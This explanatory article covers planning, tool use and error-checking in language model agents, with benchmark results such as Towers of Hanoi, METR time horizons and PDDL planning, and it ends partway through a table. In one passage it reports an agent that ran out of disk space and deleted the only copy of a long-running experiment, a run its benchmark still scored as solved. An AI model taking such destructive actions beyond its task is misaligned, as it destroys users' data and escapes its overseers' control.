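# Multi-step planning and self-verification in language model agents

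## What do planning, tool use and self-checking mean for a language model agent?

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model requests an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then requests the next action. Companies use such agents to repair software, search for information and operate office programs. These tasks require planning (working out which actions lead to a goal), tool use (acting through programs outside the model) and self-checking (noticing that something has gone wrong). Many current models also write long passages of reasoning as they work, and it is not obvious how much they depend on that writing. An agent may succeed because of computation inside the network, the steps it wrote down, or tools that reported its errors, and it is seldom possible to distinguish these from a single benchmark score.

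### Tokens, forward passes and the loop

A language model works on tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass and goes through a fixed number of layers, so a token that is hard to predict gets no more successive operations than an easy one. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes, and each pass can use all the tokens chosen before it.

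This procedure allows a model to write other text before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a sample problem about tennis balls with only its final answer, the model replied that the cafeteria had 27 apples. When the sample also showed its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9. The first reply is a direct answer, given at once. The second contains a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes as text before its answer or action. A single pass can only do a limited amount of computation, so it helps that later passes can read the 3 instead of working it out again.

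A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that reach a good result), to write a long chain of thought before answering. Many such models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns this reasoning phase on or off or sets its length. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Steering thinking*, the Claude models decide for each request whether to think, and the developer's "effort" level only influences that decision. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic leaves thinking on by default but omits its text from the response, so an answer that looks direct may follow a long chain of thought.

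The software around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message without a call. The prompt grows with every round, but it has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one query. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

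Definitions of "agent" vary. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the term only for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and uses "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has fixed the steps in advance.

### A failing test, step by step

Suppose a user reports a failing test in a small Python project. The function `parse_date` should read "03/04/2025" as 3 April, but it returns 4 March.

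1. The model calls a shell tool with a command that prints the file `dates.py`. The harness runs the command and appends the file's text to the prompt. The function reads dates with the pattern `%m/%d/%Y`, month first.
2. The model forms a plan: put the day first, then run the test.
3. It calls an editing tool, which changes the pattern to `%d/%m/%Y`.
4. It runs the test. The original date now comes out right, but the test stops at a later line with an error: "2025-04-03" does not match the pattern. The test had contained a year-first date all along, and the first failure had kept it from getting that far.
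5. The model revises its plan. The function should try the year-first pattern, then fall back on the day-first one. It edits the file again.
6. The test passes, and the model sends the user a closing message, which ends the loop.

A programmer might need ten minutes for this task. Researchers also measure much longer tasks by how long a human expert would need. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which they predict the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

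**Planning** involves a state, actions and a goal. Here the state is the contents of the project, the actions are whatever the tools allow, and the goal is a passing test. A valid plan is a sequence of allowed actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. The plan in step 2 was sensible but not valid, and the model could not have known this because it had not seen the whole test. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent's position formally. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* and chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>* based on a context *c<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o<sub>t</sub>*), the record of everything observed and done so far. The model has access only to this record, not to the state itself, so revising the plan is a normal part of planning. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language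 Models* (2026) includes revision in its account of scientific agents, which split a research goal into steps, choose the next tool and change the plan as evidence arrives.

The plan is harder to locate. It may be written in the text, and Codex has a tool for writing and updating one. It may exist only inside the network as latent planning, meaning an internal representation of a later output that causes that output and shapes the text leading to it. There may also be no plan. Every step in the example is also a reasonable reaction to the latest piece of text, so a model that never planned more than one action ahead could have produced the same record. Success at a long task is therefore weak evidence that a model planned ahead.

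**Tool use** requires a model to decide which tool to call, when to call it, what arguments to pass and how to use the result (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Toolformer*). The Toolformer model wrote each call as part of its text. At a special marker, the software stopped generating, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue. A model can get any one of these four decisions wrong while getting the others right. For example, Anthropic's engineers found that their coding agent got relative file paths wrong after it had moved out of the project's main directory. The errors stopped when they changed the tool to require absolute paths, so the weakness lay partly in the tool's design.

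Deciding when to call a tool can matter more than one would expect. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) took grade-school word problems, moved the facts into a database of documents, and gave models only the question and a search tool. GPT-5 solved 67% of the problems and DeepSeek-V3 solved 19%, although both can easily do the arithmetic when the facts are in the prompt. OpenAI's o3, which solved 68%, made about 13 tool calls per problem, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged fewer than one, so much of DeepSeek-V3's shortfall seems to come from not searching for the facts.

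**Checking** takes two forms. In self-verification, the model judges whether its own output is correct, without outside evidence. After step 3, for instance, it might have reread its edit and wrongly concluded that the function was now correct. An external verifier, such as a test suite, a compiler or a plan validator, checks the output from outside the model. In step 4, the test exposed the error. Self-verification takes few resources and works where no test exists, but a model can only correct a mistake it has detected. Ryo Kamoi of Penn State University, interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, considers detection the bottleneck.

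Some checks rely partly on an external tool and partly on the model's own judgment. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model write its own unit tests, then ran them in an interpreter. The model still supplies the expected results, so if it has misread the task, it may repeat the mistake in the tests.

External verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose another part of the project passes American dates to `parse_date`, and no test covers that use. The repaired function will now turn 4 March into 3 April in that part of the project, and the test suite will still pass the patch. The false acceptance rate measures this kind of error as the share of wrong outputs that a check passes as correct. If 20 out of 100 patches are wrong and the suite passes 5 of those 20, the rate is 25%.

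### How the methods developed

The parts of this loop arrived within about three years. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that eight worked examples in a prompt could more than double the accuracy of the largest models on grade-school word problems, though the method helped only at around 100 billion parameters and above. Yao and colleagues then combined written thoughts with actions in a method called ReAct. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, their best prompt succeeded in 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt with the thoughts removed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's performance to the close resemblance between the sample games and the test games rather than to the interleaved reasoning. That resemblance cannot fully explain the gap between the two prompts, since Yao and colleagues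 built both from the same sample games. Early in 2023 Schick and colleagues moved tool use from the prompt into training with Toolformer, keeping a sample call only if its result made the following text easier for the model to predict. Reflexion added retries, in which the agent writes a note on why it failed and reads it before the next attempt, and it completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld games. A crude rule triggered the reflection, such as more than 30 actions without finishing. Reasoning models followed in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own chain of thought. It averaged 74% on a competition mathematics exam, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a comparable training process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

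### Three meanings of "without explicit reasoning steps"

Once developers could switch off a model's thinking, they could also study what the model achieves without it. The phrase "without explicit reasoning steps" covers at least three situations, and results from one do not apply to the others.

The strictest case is the direct answer, where someone shows the model `dates.py` and the complete test, and the model starts writing the corrected function with its first token. Even this takes more than one forward pass, because the function is dozens of tokens long and each token can build on the ones before it. The answer would have to be a single token to isolate what one pass can do.

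A model may still write out its working when thinking mode is off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models, which offer both modes on one set of weights. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote about 4,060 tokens per problem, including phrases such as "wait", on a set of competition problems whose answers are whole numbers of at most three digits. A second model, used as a judge, found reasoning in the visible text of 92–100% of the thinking-off outputs across three model sizes and three benchmarks. Some working was to be expected, because the paper's sample prompt asks the model to reason step by step. But the comparison model, an older one with no thinking mode, wrote about 1,730 tokens per problem, which is also far more than a direct answer needs. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) concludes that the thinking-off setting "behaves like a softened form of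 thinking".

Training can further blur the line between thinking and non-thinking modes. Several groups have trained such models with thinking off and reported better scores in that mode. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) computed the difference between a model's average internal activations with thinking on and with thinking off. Shifting the original model's activations along that difference, without changing its weights, recovered 92–110% of the accuracy gain of the best trained version and made verbal markers of reasoning much more common in its outputs. Shifting trained versions in the opposite direction removed 54.5% of their gain on average. A large part of the improvement was therefore thinking behaviour that had moved into the non-thinking mode. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning. Interpreting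 a "non-thinking" score therefore requires checking the model's outputs for reasoning.

The last case is an agent loop with thinking mode off. The model may write no reasoning between actions, but its past actions and their results stay in the text, and it can still chain tool calls. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives a partial example, in which Claude thinks once at the start, calls a calculator, gets 7,500, then queries a database and compares the two figures without thinking again.

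Such a loop still allows many steps of computation. A result from the network's top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token. If the network has *L* layers and the agent emits *n* tokens over the whole task, a chain of dependent operations can run through up to *n* × *L* layers, compared with *L* in a single pass. In the date example, the model can print the file, edit it after seeing the contents, and revise the edit after seeing the error, without having to work out the whole solution at once. The tools also do some of the computation. Python determined that "2025-04-03" does not fit the pattern, and the model only had to read the error message.

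Generating extra tokens is not enough on its own to improve accuracy. When Wei and colleagues had models write dots instead of reasoning, one for each character in the equation needed, accuracy was about the same as when the models answered directly. Unlike a dot, a tool call has content that depends on what came before, and its result adds new information. But a tool call can express little of the model's reasoning. A command that opens a file, for example, can't also note that the date "03/04" is ambiguous, so a model that notices this without writing it down may have to work it out again at the next step.

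Agents find ways around the restriction. Codex's planning tool accepts free text, and Anthropic has described a "think" tool that lets the model stop and reason during a series of calls. A model can also reason in code comments. Switching thinking off can also cause problems unrelated to reasoning. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 with thinking disabled occasionally emits a tool call as plain text. A harness that expects a structured call may not run it, and the agent then fails a task it may have understood.

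## Why do long tasks fail, and how much does catching errors help?

An agent can run for hundreds of steps, and any of them can go wrong. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of earlier steps, and one failed step ruins the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

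If the agent catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors before they do damage, the error rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). With *p* at 99% and *c* at 90%, the remaining error rate is 0.1% per step, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without an unrepaired error is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%. The table holds *p* at 99% and varies only *c*.

| Errors repaired | Remaining error per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
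|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The length of task an agent can manage is inversely proportional to the share of its errors that go unrepaired. Repairing 95% of errors instead of 90% therefore doubles that length, as does repairing 50% instead of none.

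These figures assume that the agent fixes every error it catches and that the check never rejects correct work. If a check catches 90% of errors but the agent fixes only half of those, success over 100 steps is 58% rather than 90%. Now suppose the agent repairs every error the check catches, but false alarms lead it to break one in every hundred correct steps. The error rate is then 0.1% + 0.99% = 1.09% per step, slightly worse than the 1% with no check.

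Agents working on their own may repair far less than 90% of their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps on benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. At that rate, success over 100 steps would rise only from 37% to 44%.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Errors in real runs are not independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and found that a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. This does not affect *p<sup>n</sup>*, which counts only runs with no errors. But it undermines the repair calculation, because an agent is more likely to make errors just after a mistake, when it needs to make a repair. After a first mistake, agents solved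 the task in only 30.5% of runs.

Some mistakes are dead ends. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Noticing this one step later would not have brought the data back. (The benchmark scored the run as solved.)

Steps also differ in difficulty. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of success on each of 99 steps and a 40% chance on one more, its overall success rate is 36%, almost the same as for 100 steps at 99% each. If the agent fails the hard step because it lacks the necessary knowledge, rereading its work or trying again probably won't help.

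Even so, people have drawn strong but opposite conclusions from the simple formula. Yann LeCun relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for task length. If *p<sup>H</sup>* must equal a required success rate *s*, then *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*, which is about 0.69/(1 − *p*) for *s* = 50% and *p* near 1. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.5% looks like a small improvement on a short test, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete.

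### The half-life model

Real tasks rarely come divided into steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length by the minutes a person would need. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes. If *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, it would then succeed at a task of length *t* with probability 0.5<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>. Its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by *T*.

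The research organisation METR, which fits success rates against human completion times, had put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes. Under Ord's model, that agent should succeed at 25% of tasks lasting 118 minutes and 12.5% of those lasting 177. Its 80% horizon is the value of *t* for which 0.5<sup>*t*/59</sup> = 0.8, so *t* = 59 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 59 × 0.322, or 19 minutes. METR had measured 15 minutes, which Ord considers within the margin of error. The 99% horizon would be 51 seconds.

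Ord read the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a result that makes this harder to accept for individual tasks. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes worked on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone set the odds, the half-life model would give every one of these tasks a success rate between 40% and 63%. METR usually runs each task six times. At those rates, all six runs would have the same outcome on fewer than 7% of tasks, but the agent's results were uniform on about two-thirds.

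Near its time horizon, an agent's success depends heavily on the task, which limits how much catching errors can help. If a perfect check let the agent start again after every failure, and each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a second attempt would raise the success rate to 75% and more attempts would bring it close to 100%. Under METR's pattern, assuming a 50% chance per attempt on the third of tasks with mixed results, a second attempt raises the rate only to 58%, and further attempts can't raise it above two-thirds.

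In February 2026, after another researcher reanalysed METR's data, Ord replaced the constant failure rate with a Weibull distribution in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. This adds an exponent *k*, so that the chance of success is 0.5 raised to the power (*t*/*T*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *t* is the task's length and *T* is the 50% horizon. This is the half-life model when *k* = 1, but when *k* is below 1, the risk of failure per minute declines as a task goes on. Estimates of *k* cluster around 0.6 for agents, compared with 0.37 for humans. At four times its 50% horizon, an agent with *k* = 0.6 succeeds 20% of the time, compared with 6% under the half-life model.

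Ord had noticed earlier that people in METR's data succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant failure rate predicts 0.4% success at 12 hours. (Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, but his model requires squaring it.) The human figure of *k* = 0.37 predicts 22%, which is consistent with the data.

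These curves do not show that agents become more reliable as they work, because the curves compare tasks of different lengths and do not record when a run went wrong. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, also produces an average success rate that declines more slowly than a constant half-life predicts. METR's three-way split suggests such a mixture.

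The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For the agent with a 59-minute horizon, setting *k* = 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 3 seconds instead of 51. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and its 99% horizons are about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that nobody really knows the 99% horizons. METR does not report them because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

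### Execution without planning

Sinha and colleagues built a task with steps of equal difficulty, which are needed to test whether a model gets worse during a run. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one or more words, looks up their values, adds them to a running total and reports the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. The model is given the knowledge in the dictionary and the plan in the list of words, so it only has to execute the plan.

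When given one word per turn and made to answer directly, all but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, fewer than half the runs of Qwen3-32B, the best of them, were still free of mistakes. Its accuracy per turn therefore averaged at most about 95.5% over those turns. At a constant 99%, it would have taken 69 turns for the share of error-free runs to fall below half. The models could easily look up values or add two numbers in isolation, but had trouble doing both while keeping track of a total.

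Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, right or wrong, so the drop can't be explained by a wrong total carried forward. They then replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. After an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is an effect of the longer context. It fell further as they planted more errors. They call this tendency of a model to err more after seeing its own errors self-conditioning. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse when the history contained errors.

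This may happen because language models are trained to produce likely continuations, and another mistake is likely after a record full of mistakes. Because the experimenters planted the errors, their results are better evidence that earlier errors cause later ones than the clustering of errors in ordinary agent runs, where one difficult stretch could produce several errors in a row.

Qwen3 models with thinking on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than merely continue the text. They also note that the set-up removed earlier thinking from the history, which may have let the models approach each turn afresh. Gemma3 models prompted to use a chain of thought still did worse after a faulty history,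 so writing steps down was not enough by itself.

Thinking made a large difference within a single turn too. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add up more than six. Among the thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the simple formula holds here, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 words and Claude Sonnet 4 about one per 1,900.

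Telling the models to recheck their totals helped little. Gemma3 improved in the early turns but used up its context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked much better. This suits the task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but it would be risky for an agent that has to remember what it read much earlier.

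Other work on repetitive tasks also suggests that the error rate is not constant. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy drops sharply, typically at a length between 10 and 300 items, which is far below the models' context limits. Independent errors would produce a smooth exponential decline instead. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that small errors in attention, the operation by which the network draws on earlier tokens, add up until they cross a threshold and the model predicts a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, and it matched the accuracy of three models on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions. If their explanation is right, a model can fail suddenly on a long, simple task without its reasoning having collapsed.

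The evidence is less clear for agents with tools. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. In it, Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, below the 33% that the simple formula predicts (0.758<sup>4</sup>). The paper attributes the gap to agents persisting in their errors. That explanation seems incomplete, because persisting in errors also causes failures on short tasks, and the 75.8% already includes those. The longer tasks may have had harder steps. The ten models' average was also higher than the formula predicts, falling from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones rather than to about 34%.

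### A million steps with a supplied plan

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves. In 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate dropped to zero. Later that year, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues completed the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model with no separate thinking phase.

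Their system made a fresh call to the model for every move. Each call received the rules, a solving procedure, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The calls left out the rest of the history, so the model had no past errors to imitate. The system sampled several answers for each move and accepted one only when it had *k* = 3 more votes than any other. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since confused answers tended to be long.

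If each answer is right with probability *p* and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>), where *k* is the lead required to win. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly what Meyerson and colleagues observed for shorter answers, the chance of a million correct moves without voting is effectively zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need little extra voting per step. But this depends on each call handling very few moves. As one call takes on more moves, the chance that it gets them all right shrinks, and the expected amount of computation grows exponentially.

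Voting corrects an error only if the model doesn't repeat it in most samples. On one move that needed 18 votes, the model's wrong answers came from reading a list of disks backwards. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the model took disk 14 for the top of a peg whose top disk was 2. If it had misread that position in most samples, voting would have selected the wrong answer. Discarding malformed answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

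Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting on the running total. All their votes came from a model answering directly after the same long history, so the votes probably shared many errors. In the Hanoi system, each vote started from a clean prompt, and gpt-4.1-mini wrote out its working. Even the short answer that Meyerson and colleagues give as an example uses 256 tokens for a single move. The Hanoi result is therefore not evidence that a model can do the task with direct answers.

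The result also doesn't show that a model can make a plan of this length. Every prompt gave the complete procedure: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues supplied this procedure deliberately, to separate execution from what they call insight, and they also decided in advance what counted as a step. They point out that models left to choose their own strategy most often suggest this one. The insight they supplied may be small for such a famous puzzle, but most agent tasks have no standard solution to recall. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts, so an agent cannot discard its history after every step.

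In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model itself plan how to break down multiplication problems. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit problem it was tested on and about 95% of the six-digit ones. However, the ways to split a multiplication problem are already well known.

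Failed runs on more open tasks suggest how much the supplied plan matters. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

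## Can language models produce valid plans?

The million-move Hanoi run worked because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the plan. Formal planning tasks are the easiest way to test whether a model can find a plan itself, because software can generate new problems and check every answer. On these tasks, the best reasoning models of early 2026 solved about as many problems as the best conventional planning programs, while models without a reasoning phase solved few or none. Reasoning models still fail on some puzzles that look much simpler.

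### A three-block example

In Blocksworld, a standard test domain, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, with block B beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

A formal description lists every fact that can be true or false, and a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. At the start, C is on A, A and B are on the table, B and C are clear (nothing is on top of them) and the hand is empty. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) write these as sets in *ACPBench Hard*: pre(*a*) is the set of preconditions of action *a*, add(*a*) is the set of facts it makes true, and del(*a*) is the set of facts it makes false. The action is possible in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the state (*s* − del(*a*))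 ∪ add(*a*). All other facts stay as they were.

Six actions reach the goal:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift C off A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | Holding C, A clear | C on A, C clear, hand empty |
| Put C on the table | Holding C | C on table, C clear, hand empty | Holding C |
| Pick up B | B on table, B clear, hand empty | Holding B | B on table, B clear, hand empty |
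| Put B on C | Holding B, C clear | B on C, B clear, hand empty | Holding B, C clear |
| Pick up A | A on table, A clear, hand empty | Holding A | A on table, A clear, hand empty |
| Put A on B | Holding A, B clear | A on B, A clear, hand empty | Holding A, B clear |

A plan validator checks such a list one action at a time. It compares each action's preconditions with the current state, applies the action's effects, and after the last action checks whether the goal facts hold. A plan that began by picking up A would fail at the first action because C is on top of A.

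Checking a plan takes a few simple operations per step, but finding one can be far harder. Suppose block C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first achieves half the goal but leaves A under both blocks, so the hand has to remove them before it can move A. Ten blocks can be arranged in about 59 million ways. Planning in general is PSPACE-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every task.

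Some domains have shortcuts, however. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up always produces a valid plan, though not necessarily the shortest one.

### From PlanBench to o1

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University ran many of the early tests. Their 2022 benchmark, PlanBench, includes 600 Blocksworld tasks, each with at most five blocks and a shortest plan of at most 16 steps. The group's critical study *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, followed in 2023. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) write in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that models of that time could not reliably solve even the simplest tasks, and failed almost completely when meaningless words replaced the names of actions and objects. They report very different results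 for newer models. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues stated in the title of a position paper that language models can't plan, but can help with planning when paired with external checkers.

Later that year OpenAI released o1, and The Decoder reported that it had solved 97.8% of PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks. This left little room for improvement on the benchmark, but the tasks were small and their domain is among the best known in the field. o1-preview solved only about 10–12% of problems in Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle where the player can push boxes but not pull them, according to a result cited in *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026).

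### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple looked for the point at which reasoning models break down, using four puzzles that they could make gradually larger, including the Towers of Hanoi and a version of Blocksworld. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without a reasoning phase. The models had up to 64,000 tokens and no tools.

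On the smallest puzzles, models without thinking did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. On larger ones, accuracy fell to zero with or without thinking. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference.

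Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote. He argued that the experiments had measured limits on output length and that one puzzle included instances with no solution. A full list of Hanoi moves takes about 10 tokens per move, and models sometimes stopped early and output a remark that the list was getting too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

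By Lawsen's corrected arithmetic, though, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, and an eight-disk answer needs only about 2,550. He instead suggested that models stop early to save space. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the errors come too soon for that. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, whereas a model stopping early to save space would have left a correct but unfinished list. Randomness in picking tokens was not the main cause either, since DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier without it.

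Lawsen's program test shows that the models can reproduce the procedure, which is in many textbooks, but not that they can carry it out move by move, which the Apple experiments mostly tested. A constant error rate per move can't fully explain the sudden collapse in success, even though each extra disk doubles the number of moves. An error rate of 1% would cut success to 8% at eight disks, but also to 73% at five, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect. The model's errors seem to have become more frequent as the puzzle grew.

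The complaint about impossible puzzles was correct. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The Apple group used a boat for three and kept adding pairs, but the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs. In their revised version, they dropped those cases and noted that the models had mostly failed with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings. This failure is stronger evidence about planning than the Hanoi result, because the solution is short and the model has to find it.

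Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had it solve the Hanoi puzzle a few moves at a time, which removes the output limit, and it still failed at around eight disks. But it had little trouble with River Crossing in a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably took 100 pairs across. Its worst results came with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a plan is to find, because a boat with enough room lets the model repeat one routine, whereas a tighter boat requires a search.

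### Fresh tasks from the planning competition

Corrêa and colleagues first posted their results in November 2025 and revised them in 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which researchers compare planning programs on shared problems, and generated 45 new tasks for each. Some tasks were very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model received a task in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning, along with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The model had one attempt and no tools. A program called VAL checked whether the plan was valid. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

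The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain were solved by Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three conventional planners, and by three of the models. In the "renamed" columns, random strings replaced all the names of actions, facts and objects, which does not affect a conventional planner.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | GPT-4.1 |
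|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 | 3 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 | 6 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 | 6 |
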